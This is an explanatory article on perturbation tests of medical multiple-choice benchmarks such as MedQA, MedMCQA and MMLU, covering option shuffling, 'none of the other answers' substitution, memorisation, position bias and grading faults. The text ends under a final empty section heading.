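# Perturbation tests of medical multiple-choice benchmarks for language models

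## Medical multiple-choice benchmarks and the ways to reach a correct answer

A medical multiple-choice benchmark is a fixed set of exam questions with lettered options and an answer key that lists the one correct option for each question. Researchers use these benchmarks to measure the medical ability of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model picks an option for each question, a program compares its choices with the key, and the score is the percentage that match. On MedQA, the best-known benchmark, leading models now score about 95%.

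The score depends only on the letter the model chooses, and a model can choose the right letter without any medical reasoning. One way to check for this is a perturbation test, in which researchers change part of a benchmark question and see whether the model's answer changes as it should. They may alter the stem, which is the part before the options and usually contains a patient case and a query, or the options themselves, for instance by adding a distractor (a wrong option).

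### Five benchmarks

Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, built MedQA from medical board exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. From here on, "MedQA" refers only to the English part, which has 12,723 questions in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). The questions came from real and mock exams publicly available online. Jin and colleagues shuffled the options and randomly deleted one wrong option per question, leaving four.

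Vals AI, a company that tests language models, includes a short question on its leaderboard page, *MedQA*. A 27-year-old woman has chronic bronchitis and a genetic disease marked by a mutation in a chloride transporter. Her brother has similar infections and is infertile. The test-taker must choose which statement is likely to be true of a vitamin deficiency resulting from her illness. The correct answer is that her blood may be slow to clot on a standard test. The other options are that blood vessels may grow into the cornea, that the deficiency may cause confusion with paralysed eye muscles and an unsteady gait, and that eating many raw eggs may make it worse.

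*MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) is larger than MedQA, with 193,155 four-option questions across 21 subjects. The questions come from two Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training and from mock tests for those exams. They average about 13 words, against about 117 in MedQA, so most are too short to describe a patient. One, for example, asks which statement is true of the second primary molar in the lower jaw.

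In *PubMedQA* (2019), the model gets the evidence along with the question. Jin, Dhingra and colleagues took research articles whose titles are questions, removed the conclusion from each abstract, and had two annotators with medical training label 1,000 of them "yes", "no" or "maybe". One question is whether statins before coronary bypass surgery reduce atrial fibrillation afterwards. The abstract reports a rate of 16% with statins and 33% without, and the answer is "yes".

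*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Sayed and Schuldt, 2025) describes MMLU as a general test with 15,908 questions in 57 subjects. Its medical part usually means six subjects, listed in *Small Language Models Learn Enhanced Reasoning Skills from Medical Textbooks* (2024): clinical knowledge, medical genetics, anatomy, professional medicine, college biology and college medicine. *SEMA-RAG* (2026) reports 1,089 questions in this set. Many MMLU questions test a single definition. For example, one non-medical question asks for the name of the fallacy that treats a lack of evidence as proof (appeal to ignorance).

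MedBullets is the newest and smallest of the five. For *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2024) gathered 308 questions that a study website had posted on X between April 2022 and December 2023. The questions match the later, more clinical steps of the USMLE, and none is in MedQA. In one, a 27-year-old woman has joint pain and low blood-cell counts, and the candidate causes include infection, a drug reaction and photosensitivity.

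| Benchmark | Questions available for scoring | Options | Score from blind guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 4 (a 5-option version exists) | 25% (20%) |
| MedMCQA | 4,183, because the test answers are not public | 4 | 25% |
| PubMedQA | 500 | yes, no, maybe | 33%, or 55% by always choosing "yes" |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 1,089 | 4 | 25% |
| MedBullets | 308 | 4 or 5 | 25% or 20% |

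### How MedQA filled up

The best system of 2020 correctly answered 36.7% of the English MedQA questions. *Can large language models reason about medical questions?* (Liévin, Hother and colleagues, 2024) reports later scores. In 2022 the best model trained specifically for the task scored 50.3%. Late that year Codex, an OpenAI model tuned for programming, scored 60.2%, just over the human pass mark of 60%. In 2023 GPT-4 scored 86.1% and Google's Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5%, close to the 87% that Liévin and colleagues use as the human expert score.

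Part of the rise in scores came from letting models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before choosing an answer. In 2022 researchers had to prompt for it with a cue such as "Let's think step by step", and for some models the cue did little. InstructGPT scored 46.0% when it answered directly and 46.1% on average with such cues. Codex got its 60.2% from a more elaborate procedure, with five worked examples in the prompt and a vote over 100 sampled chains of thought per question. Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps without a cue, and the effect on MedQA scores can be large. Vals AI ran Grok 4 Fast in both modes and recorded 92.1% with reasoning and 75.4% without.

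By April 2026 the top ten models in the Vals AI table were within 0.64 points of one another. OpenAI's o1, first previewed in September 2024, led with 96.5%, ahead of newer models including GPT 5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Vals AI draws 2,000 questions from MedQA and adds versions with racial stereotypes written in, so its scores are not exactly comparable with those on the standard test set. On that set, *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) measured a best score of 94.7% in September 2026. Vals AI has since archived the benchmark and does not run it on new releases, so its table has no entry for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the leading public models at the end of 2026. In September 2026 Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reported a score of 100% for Darwin, a model from a company that serves clinicians.

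A benchmark is saturated when the models of interest score so close to the ceiling that their scores no longer distinguish them. Sampling error alone explains much of this. For a model with true accuracy *p* on *n* questions, the standard error of the score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.95 and *n* = 1,273, the standard error is 0.6 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.2 points either way. The 0.15-point gap between first and third place in the Vals AI table amounts to two questions on the standard test. Most questions also don't affect the ranking. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's main comparison, all twelve models answered the same 52% of MedQA questions correctly.

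The last few percentage points of a score are also doubtful because the answer key may contain errors. Across four benchmarks, all twelve models missed the same 107 questions, and on 94 of these at least eight models chose the same answer. The key is probably wrong on some of them. If MedQA's key has errors too, a model that reasons well should miss a few questions, so a perfect score is harder to interpret than a score of 97% unless someone corrected the key first.

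Whether MedQA is saturated depends on which models are compared, and the test still separates small models from large ones. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran 61 models of all sizes on *Medmarks*, a suite of 30 medical benchmarks, and found a mean MedQA score of 78%.

### Routes to the right letter

A model can reason through the case of the woman with the chloride transporter mutation. The mutation, her bronchitis and her infertile brother point to cystic fibrosis. Thick secretions block the pancreas, so digestive enzymes fail to reach the gut and the patient absorbs fat and fat-soluble vitamins poorly. One of these is vitamin K, which the liver needs to make clotting factors, so her blood clots slowly.

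A model may not need all those steps. If it has learned from textbooks that cystic fibrosis leads to vitamin K deficiency, it can recall that fact. It can also work by elimination. The options that mention the cornea, confusion and raw eggs describe deficiencies of riboflavin, thiamine and biotin, none of which fits her disease, so one option remains. Elimination requires real knowledge, but it also requires a list of options, which patients don't provide. It is hard to tell how much the list helps. Mean accuracy fell by 31 points when Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld the options, but some stems, such as "what is likely to be true of a vitamin deficiency", are nearly unanswerable without them.

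A shortcut is a cue in the wording or the options that lets a test-taker find the answer without medical reasoning. This item may contain one, because riboflavin, thiamine and biotin dissolve in water and vitamin K does not, so a test-taker could pick the odd one out without reading the case. PubMedQA has a simpler shortcut, since a program that always answers "yes" scores 55%. Earlier studies reviewed by Nananukul and Kejriwal found that models shown only the options often do better than they would by always giving the same answer.

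The remaining way to reach a correct answer is to recall the question itself. Contamination is the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a model's training data. It is hard to avoid for MedQA because the questions were on the open web before the benchmark existed. Memorisation is when a model answers by recalling a question or answer from training, without working through the case. Contamination does not prove memorisation, since a model may still work out a question that was in its training data. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) also describes a milder form, in which a model has been trained on thousands of similar questions and solves the next one because it is familiar with the type.

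A model can answer from memory by recalling a medical fact or by recalling the test item itself, but only the fact counts as medical knowledge. Another MedQA question requires knowing that mutations in the gene *SOD1* cause some cases of the motor neurone disease ALS. Nobody can deduce this from first principles, so doctors have to learn it, and the exam exists partly to check that they have. The fact also applies to other patients with the same disease. Remembering that the answer to the question about the woman with bronchitis is "slow clotting" doesn't help with any patient, and it makes the score overestimate how well the model would do on questions it has not seen.

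In Nwadike and colleagues' working definition, memorisation reproduces a text almost exactly and survives only small changes of wording, whereas a learned association between facts survives paraphrase. The distinction is clearest for long patient cases. In a 13-word MedMCQA question, the question and the fact it tests are nearly the same string of words, and it is not obvious that memorising one can be separated from learning the other.

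The routes can also overlap. A medical expert on Liévin and colleagues' team reviewed 50 chains of thought from InstructGPT. Sixteen ended in the correct answer, and of those, four contained wrong or insufficient knowledge and two contained a faulty reasoning step. The sample is small and the model dates from 2022, but the review shows that a correct answer can follow a partly wrong argument.

### The logic of a perturbation test

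One might hope to detect memorisation by comparing old questions with new ones. Chen and colleagues did roughly that. GPT-4 answered 79.6% of MedQA's questions from the later exam steps and 66.2% of the four-option MedBullets questions, which are of the same type but more recent. They put the gap down to recency. It could equally mean that the new questions are harder, and nothing in a comparison of two different sets of questions can settle the matter. (MedBullets has aged as well: its questions have been public since 2023 at the latest, early enough for current models to have trained on them.)

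A perturbation test avoids the problem by comparing a model's answers to each question and to an altered copy of it. If the model reaches its answer by medical reasoning, and the change leaves that reasoning intact, the answer should stay the same. If the model depends on the exact wording, the position of an option or a cue that the change removes, some correct answers will become wrong. Researchers usually report the accuracy drop, which is accuracy on the original questions minus accuracy on the altered ones, in percentage points. Some also report the flip rate, the share of questions on which the chosen answer changes. The flip rate can be higher than the accuracy drop. For example, if eight answers in a hundred change from right to wrong and five change from wrong to right, the accuracy drop is 3 points but the flip rate is at least 13%.

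Scores can drop for reasons other than memorisation, which is the method's weak point. The altered question may be harder. For example, the five-option version of MedBullets is the four-option version plus one distractor. Warner and colleagues reason that the extra distractor should barely change the score of a model that is confident in its answers. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's score fell from 66.2% with four options to 60.7% with five. But if a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest, its score with *n* options is *k* + (1 − *k*)/*n*. A score of 66.2% with four options implies *k* = 0.55, and the formula then predicts 64.0% with five. The lower chance of guessing correctly would therefore account for more than 2 of the 5.5 points lost. The rest of the drop is about ten questions out of 308, which uncertain knowledge or chance could explain as easily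 as memorisation could.

A model's score on an edited benchmark can also drop for reasons unrelated to medicine. An edit may leave a question with two defensible answers or none. A model may answer correctly in a form that the grading program fails to read, which Warner and colleagues saw even with GPT-5.1. Llama 4 Maverick scored 43.3% on MedQA in Vals AI's test and 89.9% in Nananukul and Kejriwal's. The two tests used different selections of questions, but a gap that large almost certainly comes from the test set-up rather than the model's knowledge. If an unusual format causes more errors than the original format did, the score drops just as it would if the model had memorised the benchmark.

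What a failure means also depends on the kind of change. An answer-preserving change, such as reordering the options or making the woman 29 instead of 27, leaves the same medical answer correct. Such changes detect a model that has memorised the correct option's letter or relies on the exact wording. They miss a model that recognises the case and remembers "slow clotting", which is still correct, so an unchanged score does not prove reasoning.

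An answer-changing edit makes a different answer correct. If the woman's disease becomes biotinidase deficiency, an inherited failure to recycle the vitamin biotin, the option about eggs becomes correct because raw egg white binds biotin. A model that still picks slow clotting has either recalled the old item or processed the new one superficially. This kind of edit reveals more but takes more care. The editor also has to remove the bronchitis and the infertile brother, which still point to cystic fibrosis, and someone with medical training has to confirm the new answer. NOTA substitution, which replaces the correct option with "none of the other answers", falls between the two kinds of edit because the medicine stays the same but the correct choice no longer names a medical answer.

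## Changing the order of the answer options

The simplest perturbation reorders a question's answer options without changing any of the wording. The researcher updates the answer key with the correct option's new letter and asks the model the question again. In the cystic fibrosis question, "slow clotting" might move from B to D, and a model that reasons from the case should then answer D. Researchers have to leave out questions with options such as "both A and C", whose meaning changes when the other options move.

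### One shuffle or a full rotation

The quickest version of the test shuffles each question's answer options once at random. With four options, the correct answer keeps its original letter in about a quarter of the questions, and those questions test very little. A full rotation asks each question once with the correct answer in each position. This takes four runs on a four-option benchmark, but it shows how the model does on the same question wherever the correct answer appears.

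*Performance Gaps and Optimization Strategies in Chinese Medical Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how MedBench, a Chinese benchmark for medical language models, rotates the answer options. The model answers each multiple-choice question in five versions, with the correct answer at A, B, C, D and E in turn, and accuracy is the share of versions it answers correctly. A second score, robustness, measures whether its answers stay fully consistent when the order changes. Questions with more than one correct option are tested in ten orders and count as correct only if the model answers correctly in all ten.

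Between June and December 2024, ten leading models, including GPT-4, together reached an accuracy of 0.86 and a robustness of 0.94 on medical knowledge. Robustness can exceed accuracy because a model can be consistently wrong. On safety and ethics, the scores were 0.80 and 0.79, and Jiang and colleagues call the inconsistency concerning. But robustness is an all-or-nothing score, so it falls quickly as the number of versions grows. A model that gives its usual answer 95% of the time, independently in each version, is consistent across five versions on 77% of questions (0.95⁵). Measuring how much of the inconsistency comes from the order of the options would also require asking each question five times in the same order.

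*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reorders the options in MMLU so that the correct answer to every question is A in one run, B in the next, and so on. Each run's score is the model's accuracy when the correct answer is in that position.

### Preferred positions and memorised letters

A score can drop after shuffling because the model favours a position, for instance by choosing A whenever it is unsure, or because it has memorised a letter, such as B, as the answer to a particular question. The table shows how rotating the options distinguishes these causes, using two questions whose correct answers were originally B and D.

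| Correct answer placed at | Model that reasons | Model that always picks A | Memorised letter, question 1 (originally B) | Memorised letter, question 2 (originally D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A, correct | A, correct | B, wrong | D, wrong |
| B | B, correct | A, wrong | B, correct | D, wrong |
| C | C, correct | A, wrong | B, wrong | D, wrong |
| D | D, correct | A, wrong | B, wrong | D, correct |

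Both faulty models score 25% over the full rotation, so the average does not distinguish them, but the positions of their correct answers do. The model that always picks A is right when the correct answer is at A, while the model with memorised letters is right when the correct answer is at the question's original letter. Telling them apart takes many questions, because the two would behave identically on a single question whose original answer was A.

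The score on the original order also helps. A model that had memorised the letter of every correct answer would score 100% on the original benchmark and about 25% after a random shuffle, whereas a model that always picks A would score about 25% both times if the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters. A strong preference for one position can therefore lower a model's score on both versions without causing a drop between them.

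If the correct answers are unevenly spread across the letters, a model's preference for one letter can cause a drop in accuracy when the options are shuffled, but only a limited one. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, found that A was the correct answer to 32.2% of the 4,183 MedMCQA questions available for scoring. The accuracy of a model that always picked A would fall from 32.2% to 25% after a random shuffle, a drop of about 7 points.

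Researchers knew about position preferences well before they tested medical benchmarks for them. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) traced the preference mainly to the letters, since models gave some letters a higher probability before taking the options into account. A preference for a place in the list, such as first or last, had a smaller and less regular effect. Ordinary shuffling cannot separate the two preferences, because the first option is always labelled A. The paper's correction method, PriDe, estimates a model's built-in preference for each letter and removes it from the predictions.

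### Counting changed answers

When the options move, researchers have to compute the flip rate from the text of the chosen option, since its letter should change. Some instead report the same-content rate, the share of questions on which the model picks the same text in both orders. The flip rate is 100% minus this share. A program that compares letters will count a flip on about 75% of questions after a random shuffle, and on all of them after a rotation, even for a model that always picks the same text.

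Accuracy can stay the same while many answers flip. If, out of 100 answers, 10 change from right to wrong, 10 from wrong to right and 15 from one wrong option to another, the accuracy drop is zero, but the flip rate is 35% and the same-content rate is 65%.

### Conflicting results

Four studies from 2026 report very different effects of reordering the options. Sadanandan and Behzadan tested MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google. Xu, Gao and colleagues shuffled options for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, as a side check in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, a study of written reasoning. In *SurgiQ*, Al-Naji, Fazzari and colleagues tested 35 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on a new benchmark of 13,055 surgical questions. Afrasyab tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*.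 The table gives selected results for one random shuffle.

| Model | Study | Questions | Original | Shuffled | Accuracy drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | Sadanandan and Behzadan | 4,183 MedMCQA | 47.6% | 27.3% | 20.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Xu and colleagues | 200 MedQA | 76.5% | 32.0% | 44.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Xu and colleagues | 200 MedMCQA | 69.5% | 42.5% | 27.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Xu and colleagues | 200 MMLU, medical | 86.0% | 41.0% | 45.0 |
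| MedGemma-4B | Al-Naji and colleagues | 13,055 SurgiQ | 44.1% | 45.4% | −1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Al-Naji and colleagues | 13,055 SurgiQ | 68.1% | 68.5% | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Afrasyab | 300 MedQA | 95.3% | 95.3% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | Afrasyab | 300 MedQA | 96.0% | 96.7% | −0.7 |

Two studies tested MedGemma-4B. Its score fell by 20 points in one and rose slightly in the other. The studies used different benchmarks, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

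### MedGemma and the answer key

Sadanandan and Behzadan reordered the options in each MedMCQA question in four ways: the random shuffle, a rotation by one place, a rotation by two places, and a distractor swap, in which wrong options trade places and the correct one stays put. Accuracy was 20.2% with the one-place rotation and 21.9% with the two-place rotation. The flip rates were 57.8% for the shuffle, 72.9% for the one-place rotation, 69.7% for the two-place rotation, and 36.1% for the distractor swap. The mean of the four rates is 59.1%, the figure the paper gives for shuffling. For the distractor swap, the results table lists no change in accuracy, but the text gives a drop of 8.9 points.

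In one published example, the model clearly followed an option's position rather than its content. The question asks which of four arteries supplying the nose is not a branch of the external carotid. The model correctly chose B, the anterior ethmoidal artery. After a shuffle moved that artery to A, the model still answered B, which was now a different artery.

Such cases exist, but the overall figures probably reflect a grading fault. In a separate run on 1,000 of the questions, Sadanandan and Behzadan tested the same model with the options in four orders and converted its answers back to the original letters. Accuracy averaged 45.1%, with a standard deviation of only 1.7 points between orders. That result is hard to reconcile with scores of 20% to 27% after reordering. A preference for A cannot explain the gap, since it would lower accuracy by about 7 points at most on a random shuffle.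 Memorised answer letters cannot explain it either, since they would have lowered the scores in the four-order run too.

An answer key that still listed the old letters would explain the low scores. After a rotation, the old letter always belongs to a wrong option. A model that answers correctly with probability *p*, regardless of the order of the options, would pick that wrong option with probability (1 − *p*)/3. With *p* = 0.45, it would score 18%, a little below the reported 20.2% and 21.9%. After a random shuffle, the correct option keeps its letter a quarter of the time, so the expected score is *p*/4 + (3/4)(1 − *p*)/3, which equals 25% for any *p*. The reported score is 27.3%.

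The same explanation fits the distractor swap if the program also compared letters when it counted flips. The model answered 52.4% of the questions wrong. If two of the three wrong options trade places, about two-thirds of those wrong answers get a new letter even though the model chose the same option. That would produce an apparent flip rate of 35% with no drop in accuracy, which almost exactly matches the table.

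The four-order run is therefore the better guide to how this model responds to reordering. Average agreement between orders was 70%. The order still affected many answers, but far fewer than a flip rate of 59.1% would suggest. A majority vote over the four orders scored 49.0%, about 4 percentage points above the average for a single order.

### The outlier, GPT-4o-mini

Xu and colleagues put each question's options in one fixed random order and asked GPT-4o-mini again. The model chose the same answer content for 28.5% of questions on MedQA, 46.5% on MedMCQA and 43.0% on the medical part of MMLU. They conclude that the model is highly sensitive to option position.

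A preference for one answer position cannot explain the result on MedQA. MedQA's builders shuffled the options, so the correct answers should be spread about evenly across the letters, and a model that relied on position could not have scored 76.5%. Random variation does not explain the result either, because in the main experiment the same model changed only about 5% of its answers after edits to the clinical details.

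The remaining explanations are memorised letters or a technical fault. A memorised letter is still correct after a quarter of random shuffles, so if memorisation explained the whole drop of 44.5 points, GPT-4o-mini would have answered about 59% of the MedQA questions from a memorised letter (44.5/0.75), and 60% of the MMLU questions. That would be an extraordinary amount of memorisation, and the test includes no independent check for it.

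Xu and colleagues do not say whether they updated the answer key. If they had kept the old key throughout, the expected score would be 25% on each benchmark, and two of the three scores are far above that. They could also have applied the permutation in the wrong direction when updating the key. With four options, this gives the right letter half the time, and a model that always chose the same answer wherever it appeared would then score about 42% on MedQA, 40% on MedMCQA and 45% on MMLU. The reported scores for MedMCQA and MMLU (42.5% and 41.0%) are within sampling error of these figures, but the 32.0% for MedQA is about ten points too low.

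The arithmetic makes a fault plausible but does not prove it. The code is available only on request, and the saved outputs for closed models contain only the answer letters. Rerunning the test with the model writing out the text of its chosen option would show whether there was a fault. Until someone does this, the result is weak evidence that GPT-4o-mini depends on option order.

### Why SurgiQ scores barely moved

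Al-Naji and colleagues say that they updated the answer key. Most models' scores changed by less than 2 points, including those of older medical models such as BioMistral-7B (47.1% to 46.8%). The two large exceptions were Qwen2.5-32B, which lost 6.3 points, and TxGemma-9B-Chat, which gained 14.7 (28.8% to 43.5%). Shuffling can't add surgical knowledge, so the gain suggests that something else differed between the two runs.

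They read the small changes as a sign that most models are reasonably robust to answer order. The test could hardly have shown otherwise, because they had already shuffled the options when they built the benchmark, leaving between 23.8% and 26.9% of the correct answers at each letter. The test compared one random order with another, so a model with a strong preference for A would lose about as many points in both. Models were also unlikely to have memorised the answer letters, since the questions were new. Accuracy for each position, or a same-content rate, would have been more informative. The test does show that MedGemma-4B's score need not collapse when the options are reordered and the answer key is updated to match.

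### Scoring, prompts and model generation

Without the two doubtful results, there is much less disagreement to explain, and differences in scoring may explain some of it. A program can read the letter from the model's written answer, or it can take the letter to which the model assigns the highest probability, as in the SurgiQ test. For MedGemma-4B on MedMCQA, the second method raised accuracy from 47.6% to 51.8%. It also cut Sadanandan and Behzadan's index of position preference from 0.137 to 0.013, where 0 means that the model picks each letter as often as it is correct. *SCOPE* (2025) cites earlier work that found the opposite, that models are less sensitive to position when researchers score the written answer. The effect may well differ between models.

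The prompt also affects how often a model chooses A, at least for a small model. MedGemma-4B chose A on 45.9% of the questions when asked for just a letter, and on 76.0% when the prompt included three worked examples. With a chain of thought it chose A on 52.3%, but the grading program may have inflated this figure. The model could write at most 256 tokens (words or parts of words), and the program took the first valid letter it found. In one printed answer, the model began by discussing option A and reached the token limit, and the program recorded A as its choice.

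A model's size and generation also seem to affect how much its score changes with option order. Warner and colleagues ran most of their multiple-choice benchmarks three times, once in the original order and twice shuffled, and found that smaller models generally varied more. Larger models varied too. On M-ARC, a small benchmark in their suite, Grok 4's best and worst scores were 11 points apart. They then repeated the test without changing the order, which shows how much a score varies by chance, and the gap shrank to 2 points. For GPT-5.1 it shrank from 5 points to 3, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 5 to 2. Option order had a clear effect on Grok 4 and at most a small one on the other two.

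Reordering the options barely changed the MedQA scores of the four models in Afrasyab's study. On the first 100 questions, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each lost one correct answer and gained another, Grok 4.3 lost two and gained one, and GPT-5.5 gained four and lost none. None of these changes was significant under McNemar's test, which compares paired answers. On 300 questions, no score changed by more than 0.7 points. On 200 MedMCQA questions, all four scores fell by 1.5 to 2.5 points, or three to five questions. A slight preference for option A could contribute to this drop, since A is correct more often in the original MedMCQA order.

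These models are newer and stronger than MedGemma-4B, and the prompt let them reason before giving a letter, so the comparison cannot show which difference made them stable. Given their MedQA scores, they probably relied on memorised letters for a few questions at most. They could still have memorised the text of the correct option, which shuffling does not change.

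## Replacing the correct answer with "none of the other answers"

NOTA substitution removes the text of the correct option, which shuffling leaves in the list. In the cystic fibrosis question, "none of the other answers" would replace the statement about slow clotting and become the correct answer, while the stem and the three distractors would stay the same.

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco proposed this substitution in *None of the Others* (February 2025) as a general way to separate reasoning from memorisation in multiple-choice tests. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues applied it to MedQA in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (August 2025).

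### How the substitution is meant to work

The correct option is usually associated with something in the stem, as slow clotting is with cystic fibrosis, and a model can use that association to choose the option without working through the case. "None of the other answers" is not associated with any disease, so Sánchez Salido and colleagues argue that a model can reach it only by ruling out every distractor.

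They also expected association to mislead models. Exam writers often include "none of the others" as an option, but it is seldom correct. A model that relies on which options are usually correct will avoid it and may score below chance.

The argument is good but incomplete. If the new text takes the old option's place, the correct letter stays the same, so a model that has memorised "B" for this question still gets it right. Researchers can prevent this by also shuffling the options. Memorisation of the correct text is harder to control for. A model that has memorised "slow clotting" can choose "none of the other answers" because that text is missing, without judging a single distractor. A doctor who works out the answer before reading the options would do the same. Sánchez Salido and colleagues therefore go too far in claiming that the method "completely dissociates" the correct answer from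 anything a model has seen, and a high score after the substitution does not prove that the model reasoned.

The method also needs distractors that are wrong, not merely worse than the deleted answer. Many USMLE questions ask for the "most appropriate" next step. Suppose the deleted option is the first-choice drug for an infection and one distractor is the second choice. A doctor without the first drug would prescribe the second, so "none of the other answers" is hard to defend as the correct answer.

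### One question before and after

Bedi and colleagues illustrate the method with a MedQA question about a newborn's foot. *ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) prints what is almost certainly the same question in full. A three-week-old boy's left forefoot turns inward. His heel is in a neutral position, and the foot straightens when the doctor tickles its outer edge. The test-taker must choose the most appropriate next step.

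| Letter | Original option | After NOTA substitution |
|---|---|---|
| A | Foot abduction brace | Foot abduction brace |
| B | Arthrodesis of the forefoot (surgery to fuse joints) | Arthrodesis of the forefoot |
| C | **Reassurance** | **None of the other answers** |
| D | Tarsometatarsal capsulotomy (surgery to release tight joints) | Tarsometatarsal capsulotomy |

The boy has mild metatarsus adductus that corrects easily. According to *The Newborn Foot*, an article for family doctors, the parents of a child with this form need only reassurance, and 85% to 90% of cases identified at birth resolve by age one. A model that associates a flexible, inward-turning forefoot with reassurance can answer the original question immediately.

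After the substitution, the model has to consider each treatment. The brace is for clubfoot, in which the heel also turns inward, but this boy's heel is neutral. Both operations are too drastic for a foot that straightens when tickled. That leaves C, "none of the other answers". A model that already knows the foot needs no treatment can skip most of this reasoning, since every other option is a treatment.

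A model can also answer the original question without seeing the case. When Cocchieri and colleagues hid the stem and showed only the four options, one reasoning model wrote that it was recalling a MedQA question, guessed that the topic was metatarsus adductus or clubfoot, and chose reassurance. The prompt had told the model that it was trained on the dataset, so its claim to be recalling the question is weak evidence that it was. NOTA substitution makes it much harder to answer from the options alone. Across 1,259 MedQA questions with the stems hidden, three reasoning models scored 39% to 44% with the original options and 0.8% to 14.5% after the substitution.

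### MMLU and a private Spanish exam

Sánchez Salido and colleagues tested 16 models on two sets of questions, each in English and Spanish. The first, MMLU, is public and was written in English. The second, UNED-Access 2024, contains 1,003 university entrance questions in 11 subjects from UNED, Spain's national distance-learning university. These questions were written in Spanish and have never been public. Professional translators translated MMLU into Spanish and UNED-Access 2024 into English.

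NOTA substitution does not work on a question that already has an option such as "none of the above" or "all of the above". A script removed questions containing such wording, leaving 13,346 MMLU questions usable in both languages. In UNED-Access, almost every psychology question already had "none of the other answers" as its fourth option. The researchers deleted that option, or the whole question if the option was correct, which left 950 questions. They still computed the original UNED scores on all 1,003, so the scores before and after substitution come from slightly different sets of questions. Nobody checked by hand that the remaining distractors were all wrong.

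The prompt asked for only the letter of the correct answer. The table shows results for half the models on the English MMLU. The relative loss is the accuracy drop divided by the original accuracy.

| Model | Original | After NOTA substitution | Accuracy drop (points) | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 24 | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 46 | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 26 | 31% |
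| Llama-3-70B | 78% | 30% | 48 | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% | 12 | 17% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66% | 9% | 57 | 86% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 29% | 11 | 28% |
| Leniachat-Gemma-2B | 32% | 3% | 29 | 91% |

Every model lost accuracy, and six of the 16 scored below the 25% expected from random guessing. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 9%, which means it avoided the new option. Sánchez Salido and colleagues had predicted this avoidance, but it makes the drop harder to interpret, because a model can avoid "none of the other answers" whether or not it has memorised the original.

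### Signs of contamination

If models had memorised questions, they should lose more accuracy on a public benchmark than on a private one, and more in the original wording than in a translation. Sánchez Salido and colleagues report both patterns as signs of contamination. The table gives the average loss across the 16 models, with the drop in points calculated from the published accuracies.

| Question set | Version | Average relative loss | Average accuracy drop (points) |
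|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (public) | English, original | 56.9% | 35.6 |
| MMLU (public) | Spanish, translated | 58.4% | 34.4 |
| UNED-Access (private) | Spanish, original | 49.8% | 31.4 |
| UNED-Access (private) | English, translated | 50.2% | 32.3 |

The results show the first pattern, with models losing about 57% of their accuracy on MMLU and about 50% on UNED-Access. But as with MedQA and MedBullets, the two sets contain different questions, so contamination is only one possible reason for the larger loss on MMLU.

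Models can hardly have memorised the questions in the private UNED set, which were never public, yet they still lost half their accuracy on them, a drop of about 32 points. If the substitution lowers accuracy by that much without memorisation, memorisation would explain only about 4 of the 36 points lost on MMLU. This estimate is crude because it assumes that the two sets are otherwise alike, but it suggests that most of the MMLU drop has other causes, such as a tendency to avoid choosing "none of the other answers".

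Relative accuracy losses were slightly larger in translation than in the original language for both sets, although the abstract says that accuracy fell more in the original. In percentage points, the original lost more on MMLU and the translation lost more on UNED-Access. These differences are about a point in either direction and don't support any conclusion about contamination.

### The medical subjects of MMLU

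The appendix breaks the MMLU results down by subject, using Cohen's kappa instead of accuracy. With *M* options, kappa = (accuracy − 1/*M*)/(1 − 1/*M*), so blind guessing scores 0 and a perfect set of answers scores 1. On four-option questions, a drop of 0.10 in kappa equals a drop of 7.5 percentage points in accuracy. The English results for o3-mini, a reasoning model OpenAI released in January 2025, were as follows.

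| Subject | Kappa, original | Kappa after NOTA substitution | Approximate accuracy drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional medicine | 0.95 | 0.82 | 10 |
| Medical genetics | 0.99 | 0.82 | 13 |
| College biology | 0.96 | 0.74 | 17 |
| Clinical knowledge | 0.87 | 0.62 | 19 |
| College medicine | 0.84 | 0.58 | 20 |
| Anatomy | 0.83 | 0.55 | 21 |

When converted to accuracy, the average falls from about 93% to 77%. This 16-point drop is smaller than the 24 points o3-mini lost on all of MMLU.

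Professional medicine, where the questions are long patient cases like those in MedQA, had the smallest drop. A detailed case may give a model enough information to work out the answer without the options, whereas a short anatomy question is often unclear without them. Medical genetics doesn't fit this explanation well, since its questions are also short but the drop was only 13 points.

### A test on MedQA with a clinician's check

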